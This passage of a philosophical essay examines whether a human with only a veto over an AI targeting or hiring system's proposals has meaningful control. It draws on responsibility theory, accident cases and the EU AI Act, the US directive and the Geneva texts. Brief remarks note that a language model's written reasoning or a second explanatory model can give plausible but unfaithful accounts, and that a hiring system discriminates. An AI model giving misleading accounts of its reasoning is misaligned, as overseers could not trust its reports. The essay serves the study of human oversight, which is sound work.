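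This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that proximity is not an absolute value and serves to show how reasons relate to each other. But ranking reasons does not solve the problem either. If two responses to the mutiny both respect the law and serve the commander's plan, the ranking gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Five acceptable strikes

Suppose the officer has five acceptable ways to stop weapons leaving an arms store:

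- bomb the store at night, when the aircrew face more danger;
- send soldiers to raid it on foot;
- warn the residents and then bomb it, which gives the enemy time to move some of the weapons;
- attack the convoy later on an open road, where it might escape;
- wait a day for a smaller bomb, while the enemy goes on using the store.

These options trade off soldiers' safety, residents' safety, speed and the chance of success. None is best, and they are not equally good, but each is better than leaving the store alone.

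The system proposes only the raid. The officer has no reason to refuse, since the raid is acceptable and the system has left out nothing better. If she refused, the store would stay in use, which is worse than any of the five. She approves, and the scoring rule has determined how much danger her soldiers should face for the residents' sake.

An inspector who compared this outcome with the officer's reasons would find no fault, because her reasons support the raid as well as they support any alternative. In the night strike case, by contrast, her reasons favoured a strike that she never saw. Giving the system her values would not help here, because she has no ideal until she commits herself to one of the five, and the system makes its proposal before she does. In the earlier example with numbers, she already had an ideal, and a system that shared it proposed it.

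The officer might make the choice her own by approving it. People commit themselves to careers they drifted into, and a soldier might embrace a plan she did not make. But a person cannot choose the law over the clarinet if she does not know the clarinet was possible. An officer who knew about all five options and approved the raid could commit herself to it more fully, even though her veto could not bring about any of the other four.

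### Whether anything of moral weight is lost

A defender of the veto can reply that none of this matters morally. Whichever option the system proposes, the officer approves an acceptable action for acceptable reasons. People let others make such choices every day, as the bus passenger does with the route.

The reply is correct if the options are equal. For example, nobody needs to choose personally between two bombs that differ only in their serial numbers. The reply is less convincing if the options differ in ways that affect people. Kozlovski describes a doctor whose AI system recommends giving a donor organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the reasons permit either choice, giving the organ to A is not wrong, but the doctor still has to be able to say why A received it. Mentioning A's age is not enough if other facts, such as the number of children each patient has, favour B.

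He makes the same point with an AI meal planner that recommends a banana instead of a pear "because of its creaminess". Creaminess is a reason to eat the banana, but sweetness is a reason to eat the pear, and the explanation does not compare the two. An explanation can therefore show that an option is acceptable without showing why the system recommended it over another.

Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility, and they are affected differently:

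- *Accountability* means being open to blame or praise. He thinks that an explanation like the banana's may be enough for this, because it can show that the decision did not rest on bad reasons.
- *Answerability* means being able to explain or justify the decision. The officer can say why the raid was acceptable, but not why it took place instead of a bombing with a warning.
- *Attributability* means that the decision reflects the person's own values. The trade-off between soldiers and residents came from the scoring rule, and she may never have considered it.

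The reply is therefore right about blame but wrong about the other two. This matters more when the stakes are higher or the choice is repeated. As with the hundred noon strikes, using the same rule to choose a hundred raids would amount to a policy that nobody had adopted.

Kozlovski also suggests that people who see several reasonable options may be less inclined to contest a system's recommendation, but he does not test this.

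Some theorists want AI systems to make no recommendation when reasons leave the choice open. Kozlovski answers that this could severely limit the systems' usefulness if such cases are common. A system could instead list all the acceptable options and explain the trade-offs. This would return the choice to the officer and give her more than a veto.

The reply is strongest when someone has deliberately delegated the choice. A commander who has thought about the trade-offs might tell the system to propose whichever acceptable strike is quickest. If it does, she loses nothing she wanted to keep. The same is true of the bus passenger, who knows he is leaving the route to the driver. The five strikes are different because neither the officer nor anyone else decided to leave that choice to the software.

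### Planning before launch or deciding close to impact

An older dispute concerns when human reasons have to enter. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argued that people can control a weapon by planning its use, even if it finds and attacks targets by itself after launch. In NATO's procedure, political leaders set goals and approve broad sets of targets, such as supply depots. Planners then work through six phases:

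1. They analyse the commander's goals.
2. They identify, check and prioritise particular targets.
3. They compare the available weapons.
4. The commander assigns weapons and units to targets.
5. The assigned unit plans and carries out the mission.
6. Analysts assess the results.

Roorda thought the most important decision was the one after which nobody can influence the violence. For a sniper, it is pulling the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is the decision made at the last moment when they can still reprogram it. For a machine sent to hunt tanks, it is the launch. The person who makes this decision must be convinced that the effects will be lawful, given the weapon, the intelligence and how the situation might change. If in doubt, planners can shrink the area, shorten the mission or limit the weapon to targets that look nothing like civilian objects.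 Roorda argued that legality depends on the effects of such human decisions, and that the law does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, held that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". He required the human to make a considered and informed decision before taking a life. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, added that a human being must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". She argued that a computer programmed months or years before an operation leaves no meaningful human involvement in the killing. She thought that computers might one day do the work of experienced battlefield lawyers, but that nobody could program conscience, common sense or intuition.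 Even if a machine could copy the human conscience, she would not let it decide, because nobody can hold it accountable.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda, against Asaro and O'Connell, that control does not require a person to act close to the effect in space or time. But they think he was wrong to assume that existing procedures would be enough for any future weapon. A commander may follow every step without understanding what a complex weapon can do, or without feeling responsible for what it does.

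Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also take a middle position, a default rule with agreed exceptions. They consider control at the planning stage too permissive, especially near civilians, and of little help with targets that appear unexpectedly during an operation.

Roorda, Asaro and O'Connell were arguing about weapons that attack by themselves, but their positions also have implications for the officer and her decision-support system. An approval requirement can satisfy Asaro's demand, because the legitimacy of an attack is a yes-or-no question that she can answer about a single proposal. An override window cannot satisfy it, because an attack may go ahead without anyone having judged it legitimate. Diplomats seem to share some of this concern. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that most agree that something more meaningful than a last-minute chance to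 abort is needed.

Roorda's argument gives the officer less support than it first appears to. He thought that people exercise control when they select targets and weapons and set the conditions of an attack. Her system now finds the target and chooses the weapon and the hour. Roorda considered machines that would run the entire process, from formulating goals to launching weapons, but dismissed the idea as disturbing and "very unrealistic". Software can weaken his argument by running only part of the process. Kozlovski names Lavender and Maven as military systems that already recommend targets, a job that Roorda's human planners did in the second phase. A commander may set the goals of a campaign and an officer may check that each strike is lawful, while software chooses among the lawful strikes that would serve those goals.

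## The tracing condition applied to the person who holds the veto

When people and software share the work of targeting, each person may see only part of the process. The developers know how the software scores a target, the commander knows what the campaign is for, and the officer knows what is in the file. The tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sets a limit on how far people can divide up such knowledge. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must meet both of these requirements:

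- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Being in a position to understand is enough, so a commander who could have read the test reports but did not cannot plead ignorance. A system can respond well to reasons and still fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons, not her own.

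### From the drunk driver to the commander

The condition adapts Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, that the mechanism by which a person decides be her own. It also draws on the common idea that responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be too incapacitated to control his car when he crashes, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink when he knew that he would be driving. If he were incapacitated because someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

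The drunk driver makes both the early choice and the later mistake. With an autonomous system, several people and a good deal of software may come between the two, which can leave no one responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide where to send it. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overrate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, but there is a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

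Organisations often divide knowledge and duties, but the tracing condition requires a single person to hold both, because tracing should help to prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame afterwards. Suppose the programmers know that the weapon mistakes tractors for tanks, but have no motive to stop a launch over farmland. The commanders would stop it, but they don't know about the mistake.

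Telling the commanders would solve this problem, but they would need to know a lot. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

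An officer with a veto has less to decide than the general, but she may find the first requirement just as hard. She can read the files on 500 strikes and still learn very little about the software. To understand what it can do, she also has to know what it misses, such as people indoors or strikes with smaller bombs. The second requirement seems easier to meet because her approval is on record, but she may still not feel fully responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite several writers who warn that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible.

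Neither requirement gives her any power over the option set. If she knows that the software never proposes small bombs and accepts that she will answer for every strike she approves, she meets both. The night strike case can therefore satisfy the tracing condition even though it fails the tracking condition.

### Herbert and the accredited system

A person can have the final say and still not know what he is doing in the sense that matters. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe Herbert, a personnel manager who uses a decision-support system to make hiring decisions. Because the system is biased against Black women, it advises him to reject April. It gives no explanation, and Herbert follows the advice, with good grounds to think that the system is unbiased because it is an accredited product.

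Baum and colleagues apply the standard condition that a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. They add that one action can have several descriptions. Someone who flips a switch may turn on a light and also, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocute a neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting the neighbour. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination.

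Their verdict concerns accountability, or openness to blame. Kozlovski extends it to the other two senses of responsibility. Herbert is not *answerable* for the discrimination, because he can explain why he followed the advice but not why the system gave it, which in effect makes him the system's messenger. Nor is the discrimination *attributable* to him, because it does not reflect his values, and it would be unfair to call him a racist on this evidence.

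Herbert has more power than the officer, because he can put April on the shortlist himself, while the officer cannot add a strike. But this power helps him little if he doesn't know the system's reasons, as a second version of the story shows. Herbert reads the applications on his own and places April in the top three. She has excellent grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system ranks her in its top ten but not in its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, in which case the qualifications that led Herbert to choose her would be a reason not to hire her.

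Herbert can't tell which is true, so either keeping April or dropping her would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues point out that he couldn't sabotage the company on purpose, because he doesn't know which choice would harm it. They conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when the human agrees with it, and that it undermines his responsibility when he disagrees and his own reasons are not decisive. They concede that past results might show whom to trust, but in hiring it is hard to establish who was right.

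If an explanation showed Herbert that the system had relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and check how the system had rated similar candidates. Baum and colleagues regard him as only a candidate for responsibility until he can get such an explanation. His power to reject the system's proposals makes him the obvious person to ask about them, but he also needs to know what the system based them on.

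Kozlovski agrees that access to a system's reasons often helps, but he doubts that it is enough. Engineers sometimes build a second model to explain the first, and its explanations may be plausible without matching how the first model works. A language model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. A false but convincing explanation might be worse for Herbert than none, since he would have less reason to be suspicious.

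### Jim and the captain

Sometimes a person understands a proposal perfectly, and the problem is the alternatives. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams imagines that Jim, a traveller, arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to execute twenty inhabitants as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one. If Jim refuses, a man named Pedro will kill all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

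Jim can only approve or reject a single proposal, and he can't propose that everyone go free. The captain controls both the proposal and what happens if Jim rejects it.

Williams directed the example against utilitarianism, which treats it as obvious that Jim should shoot. He thought utilitarianism left out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and not in the same way for what others do. If Jim refuses, Pedro and the captain are the ones who kill the twenty. The idea partly protects anyone who uses a veto, because a person who refuses a bad proposal is not automatically responsible for the fallback as if they had carried it out themselves.

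*Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency* (McMahan 2010) sets out and criticises the philosopher Frances Kamm's view of who is responsible if Jim accepts. Kamm holds that all the blame for the death passes to the captain, along with any liability to punishment or compensation, because he made the offer. She thinks Jim keeps some of the responsibility in a different case, where nobody makes him an offer. In that case, he watches from a distance with a perfect brain scanner, learns that the captain would free nineteen people if someone shot one, and shoots on his own initiative. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use her reading of the original story to illustrate tracing, because it traces responsibility back to the captain, who designed Jim's choice.

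If Kamm is right, an approver could escape blame by pointing out that someone else made the proposal. McMahan argues against this by imagining a scanner that shows the captain would free nineteen people now if someone shot one, and would probably make Jim an offer if Jim approached him. It also shows that the captain is getting irritable, so his terms may soon be worse. If an offer removed Jim's responsibility, Jim would have a reason to approach the captain and wait for one, despite the risk of having to shoot two people to save eighteen. McMahan finds it hard to believe that Jim has any reason to take that risk. He also doubts that the captain can determine who is to blame by choosing whether to make an offer.

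On McMahan's view, Jim can be blameless with or without an offer, as long as he shoots only to save as many people as he can. He is blameless because he has a good enough reason to shoot, and the captain's invitation adds nothing to that reason. Someone who acts for another without such a reason is in a worse position. Kamm thinks a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord may act permissibly and leave all the responsibility with the landlord. McMahan replies that if the eviction is wrong, the lawyer acts wrongly too, although his professional role may excuse him. McMahan also mentions Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which some people reluctant to hurt a stranger carried on once the experimenter said the responsibility would not be theirs.

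McMahan's argument is stronger, and it separates two things an approver might have to answer for, her choice and the options she was given. The officer who approves the noon strike may be justified, as Jim is, if leaving the arms store standing would be worse. But that does not explain why noon was the only hour on offer. In Jim's case, the captain has to answer for the limited options.

Software fixed the officer's options, and nobody can blame or punish software. This doesn't affect her justification. McMahan notes that Jim could permissibly shoot one person to save nineteen even if the threat were a natural event. But if a landslide had threatened the twenty, nobody would be responsible for Jim having to make this terrible choice, and the software might seem like the landslide.

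Baum and colleagues reject that comparison. They contrast April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. People set up and used the system that harmed April, whereas nobody caused Berta's disaster, so April can reasonably want someone to blame. Responsibility for a machine's option set should therefore go to those who built the machine, bought it or gave it its task.

However, responsibility may not trace back to the developers. Baum and colleagues explain that they often cannot test for bias against a group because their data do not record who belongs to it. Releasing a system that goes wrong in rare cases may also have been no mistake, if nobody could have built a better one. Some philosophers would hold the people who set an AI agent's terms answerable even without fault. Unless they are right, there can be a responsibility gap for the option set even when the officer is fully responsible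 for approving what was in it.

### The duty to check beforehand

A veto-holder can do something about a bad option set before she sees any proposals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airline pilot to explain this. Modern aircraft have a collision-avoidance system that steers them away from other planes. In a split-second emergency, the pilot lets the system act by default, but he may override it, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system.

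The pilot has almost no time to think in such an emergency, so van den Hoven places much of the pilot's duty earlier. Before he starts work, the pilot should check that his working environment will allow him to do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check, as the drunk driver's traces back to the drinking.

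Before her first shift, the officer could ask whether the reject button works and how quickly, what the file leaves out, which weapons and hours the software can propose, and what happens after a refusal. The last two questions concern the option set and the fallback, which she cannot learn about from individual proposals, however carefully she reads them. If she discovers that the software never proposes small bombs and she takes the post without raising the matter, she can't later excuse a hundred noon strikes by saying that she was offered nothing better.

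The duty also helps explain why Herbert seems innocent. He could not inspect the system himself, but he had reason to believe that a trustworthy body had done so for him. If that body was careless, it is responsible for the discrimination rather than Herbert.

No one can check everything, so the pilot depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them fails in a way the pilot could not have discovered, the responsibility traces back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to build systems that users can examine without undue difficulty. If the officer asks which strikes the software can propose and nobody can tell her, the failure is the designers' rather than hers.

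One check is also not enough because an update may remove a weapon from the software's repertoire overnight. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes the duty to take care of a task from liability for one's actions and the obligation to justify them. She observes that the debate about AI has concentrated on liability and, to some extent, on justification. The duty to check is part of the duty to take care of a task, and it continues for as long as the person does the job.

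Checking gives the officer knowledge but no new power. If her superiors will not change the software, she can only accept the post or decline it. Declining also has a consequence, because the post may then go to someone who never asks about small bombs. Williams describes a similar choice faced by George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work. If George turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, it will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal.

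### Blame for the nearest person

Baum and colleagues want a human to make the final decision partly because so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. A person who could have rejected the system's advice is easy to identify, but Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

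One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. The press at first blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

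The pattern recurred in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver may also have been watching a video, which would make her partly responsible. Elish objects that attention focused on her and moved away from the people who had designed her job.

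The example closest to a veto is a feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would decide when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change by clicking the turn signal. The click would record that the driver had authorised the manoeuvre, regardless of what he had seen.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the facts emerged slowly, the technicians had no way to know about the fault, and the machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. An officer with a veto is more likely to be blamed than those technicians were, because the software that proposed the noon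 strike worked as designed and her approval is the most visible human act in the record.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and mainly on American news coverage, so her cases do not establish how often blame is misplaced. They do show that finding a person to blame is different from satisfying the tracing condition. Kozlovski makes the same point about the Arizona crash. To satisfy the condition, a company has to give the safety driver suitable training and a system in which she can act on her responsibility, rather than arbitrarily naming her as the responsible person.

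### What the approver has to answer for

The operators at Three Mile Island faced a mass of alarms and misleading instruments. An officer whose approval is required and who has ample time is in a much better position. She could have asked how the software identified the barracks, waited for the drone to make another pass, or refused. If she approved anyway, she cannot say that the machine decided.

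The same reply applies to Herbert when he disagrees with the system. He knows that he can't tell who is right. He could demand an explanation, compare the system's ratings of similar candidates, or delay the shortlist. If he drops April without doing any of this, he may still not be to blame for discrimination, but he has to answer for acting on advice that he could not assess. Kozlovski's comparison with a messenger goes too far, because a messenger has no authority to change the verdict he delivers.

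This reply holds only to the extent that the officer had real opportunities to wait, ask or refuse. Under an override window, waiting for more information lets the strike go ahead. If nobody is on duty to answer her questions, it is pointless to say that she could have asked. And if refusing would leave her own soldiers under fire, she may have been right to approve a strike she disliked.

Even with real opportunities, what the officer answers for depends on how one describes her action. She approved a noon strike that endangered shoppers, and if she could have asked about a safer hour, she approved it without asking. She can tell a shopper's widow why she said yes, but to learn why the bomb fell while the street was full, the widow needs someone who understood how the software came to propose that hour and who accepts responsibility for it. If no such person exists, blaming the officer for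 the hour would only hide that fact.

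## Other standards of control and what legal texts require

Military experts, lawyers and regulators often judge human control by standards other than the tracking and tracing conditions. Some of these standards concern what an operator knows, and others concern a person's role or the remaining risk. An officer with a veto can meet many of them for a single strike. The standards differ on whether anyone must compare that strike with the alternatives.

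### What the operator has to know

By Horowitz and Scharre's standard, an attentive officer with a full file, proper training and a tested system seems to have meaningful human control over the noon strike, even though software picked the target. She makes an informed, conscious decision about the strike.

They also require her to know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful. This is harder than it looks, because the law of war regulates the choice between attacks as well as each attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains both of these duties:

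- People who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it.
- They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The officer can use her veto to carry out the duty to cancel, but the duty to choose between weapons and methods requires someone who can compare them. If her side could have destroyed the arms store just as well at night with a smaller bomb, the noon strike may be unlawful even though the danger to the shoppers is not excessive. She cannot check whether there was such an alternative if her file covers only the noon strike.

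Horowitz and Scharre could answer that other staff normally compare weapons and strike times, so the officer only needs good grounds to believe they have done so. Pilots rely on planners in this way. The answer fails if the software picked the time and nobody checked what else was possible. In that case their standard requires her to find out about the alternatives, but she need not be able to order one. If she learned about the night strike, she would probably have to refuse the noon strike.

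### Three human roles

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from three kinds of objection to autonomous weapons, which concern compliance with the law of war, responsibility and human dignity. They use these objections to derive three roles that people must keep.

As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. The need for this role depends on what machines can do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that cautiously programmed weapons might obey the law of war better than soldiers, partly because they would feel no fear or anger, but he acknowledged "daunting problems", such as building software that can tell targets apart better than people can. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that present and foreseeable weapons often fall short of a well-trained, conscientious soldier, so someone has to catch their mistakes. A veto suits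 this role well, because the officer can reject the strike if she sees a child at the gate. It does not protect against mistakes she cannot see, such as a file that lists a school as a barracks.

A person acting as an *accountability attractor* can be held legally responsible for an attack that breaks the rules. A veto only partly fits this role, because a recorded approval shows who authorised the strike but not who is responsible for choosing its hour.

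As a *moral agency enactor*, a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, so that they are not left to a machine without moral agency. A veto fits this role worst. Suppose the enemy has two equally important arms stores, one beside a market and one beside a clinic, and the software proposes only the one beside the market. The officer decides whether the danger to the shoppers is acceptable, but no human decides that the shoppers should face it rather than the patients.

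Even in the exceptional cases where Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a veto, people must still have all three roles. This is plausible for a system that intercepts rockets, because its choice of target is not a choice of whom to kill. It is less clear for attacks on the high seas, where there may be no civilians nearby but the choice of ship still determines which sailors die.

### Effective oversight and control gaps

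Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider AI systems in general. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- The person has sufficient *causal power* over the system and its effects.
- The person has suitable *epistemic access*, which means knowledge of the relevant aspects of the situation.
- The person has *self-control* and so can act on their own decisions.
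- The person has *fitting intentions* for the role.

Self-control and fitting intentions depend on more than the equipment. An exhausted officer may lack self-control, and an officer who approves everything to meet a quota lacks fitting intentions, even if the reject button works.

Whether a veto gives her sufficient causal power depends on which risk she is supposed to reduce. She can protect the child at the gate by refusing a proposal. But if the software keeps proposing needlessly dangerous hours, she can avoid them only by giving up the targets. Someone who can change the software's settings can avoid those hours without giving up the targets.

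Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, deny that autonomous machines create responsibility gaps. If nobody did anything wrong, the harm is blameless. If somebody did, the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a *control gap*. An autonomous machine has causal control over what it does, but it lacks guidance control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense. Its makers should therefore get it to imitate guidance control closely enough to keep the risk morally acceptable, and there is a control gap if they fail.

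By this standard, a veto matters only to the extent that it reduces risk. Suppose the software proposes 100 strikes, of which 30 would endanger civilians needlessly. In ten of these, the officer could spot the problem by reading the file carefully. In the other 20, waiting until night would avoid the danger, but the software never includes that option. She stops nine of the ten but approves the 20 because each seems better than leaving the target alone. As a result, 21 needlessly dangerous strikes go ahead, and even if she read every file perfectly, 20 would. Developers could prevent those 20 by making the software compare different hours, without giving anyone a veto.

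Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are right to draw attention to design, but their case for no longer worrying about responsibility is weaker, because the shopper's widow may want an explanation even if nobody is to blame.

### Miller's defence of some on-the-loop weapons

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that leave the human out of the loop. He thinks some weapons with a human on the loop, and thus an override window, may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions, but Sharkey rejected override windows altogether.

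Miller treats control as a matter of degree, so a somewhat unpredictable weapon can still be under enough human control. How much is enough depends on factors such as the weapon's range and firepower, the quality of its sensors, whether it can learn during a mission, how close civilians are and what is at stake in the war. One of his examples is trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago.

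Miller thinks human controllers are necessary because software can't recognise moral properties such as innocence. Programmers have to give it physical stand-ins. For example, they might tell it to shoot only at armed figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else nearby. The weapon's selections therefore reflect human reasons, but only those of a few programmers and commanders, reduced to features that a sensor can detect. Miller doubts that any such stand-ins will reliably match moral judgement, partly because what is proportionate depends on what is at stake in the battle. A veto is therefore useful, because a person watching the video could recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender even though he still fits the description of an armed figure in light blue.

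Miller's definition of a *controlling agent*, which covers machines as well as people, is less favourable to the veto. Such an agent uses data to cause something else to act, and selects an action "from an array of options". It also monitors and corrects the results, and has some independence from other controllers. The officer's software fits this definition better than she does, because it selects from many targets, weapons and hours, while she can only approve or reject what it proposes.

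Miller would reply that the officer, unlike the software, can be morally responsible. But he also requires that controllers have roles and equipment designed to let them exercise moral judgement responsibly, and that their control lead to morally correct actions as far as practically possible. If a night strike would spare the shoppers, a role that lets the officer only approve or reject the noon strike does not meet these requirements.

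### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has strict rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who oversees a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
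- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the usual name for the uncritical acceptance of a computer's suggestions that worried Sharkey;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a decision has only two possible outcomes, these powers amount to more than a veto. For example, if a credit-scoring system recommends refusing a loan, a clerk who reverses the recommendation grants the loan. These powers are much weaker when the system has already narrowed a large set of options. A recruiter who sees ten of a thousand applications can reject any of the ten, but may never learn of a better applicant ranked 200th.

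Article 14 also sets a strict approval requirement for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although lawmakers can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The check allows the two people to reject a false match, but it does not help them find someone the system missed.

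Other articles of the Act require providers to reduce risks through design and to use suitable training data. Providers therefore influence a system's options before anyone uses it, but Article 14 gives the overseer no say in this.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither timetable applies to the officer's software, because the Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

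### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains in a primer that this requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

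One of the directive's more specific requirements is that a weapon complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commanders and operators. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also lets a person intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

As Amoroso and Tamburrini note, the directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets once activated. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software can still find possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention and rank them, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The officer's weapon appears to be semi-autonomous, with her approval counting as selection.

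Under the directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons do not need this special review. An operator's power to approve targets therefore leads to less scrutiny of the weapon, even though software may have determined which targets she considers.

### The Geneva text

The Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons proceed by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with a "set of elements" that a future agreement could include. The report, as quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes such systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

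Under this wording, the elements cover a weapon that attacks unless the officer stops it, because it can act without her intervention. They seem not to cover a weapon that has to wait for her approval, unless someone can switch the approval step off. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated for the record on its last day that a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for.

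The chair also explained that a weapon counts as autonomous under the elements if the people who plan an attack specify only a class of targets and the weapon determines which ones to attack, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation.

Decision-support software is harder to classify. Sari describes a network in which one part finds a target, another validates it and a third attacks it, and the parts may swap roles as circumstances change. The text's description of an autonomous weapon depends on capability, so a program might count as part of a weapon merely because it could supply one with information. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which Sari thinks would have included only components with a meaningful link to a weapon.

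GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, sets out in detail what control might involve. Among other measures, states should ensure that:

- a human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command;
- people can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
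- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention;
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

Only deactivation gives a human the power to stop the weapon, and the draft would accept a self-destruct mechanism instead. The limits on targets, time and place reflect human reasons and are set before the weapon selects a target. But like the officer's ceiling on total force, they only rule options out.

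Such limits can also be too loose. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe Israel's Harpy NG, which can search an assigned area for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them without further human intervention. People choose the type of target and the area, but civilians may come near a radar long after launch.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation separate from ICRAC, wanted stricter limits. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This second limit would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target but may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts had included this limit, but the July 2026 draft left it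 out.

In the group's final week, delegations disagreed about whether human control has to continue after launch. One proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records these positions:

- Singapore called the proposal impossible to put into practice, because an air defence system may have only seconds to respond to a threat.
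- Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon.
- The ICRC held that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects and does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself.
- Bangladesh warned against letting human involvement become "merely remote or procedural".

Under their positions, Singapore and Israel would rely mainly on people who shape an attack beforehand and may be unable to stop it, whereas the officer can stop an attack but has no part in shaping it.

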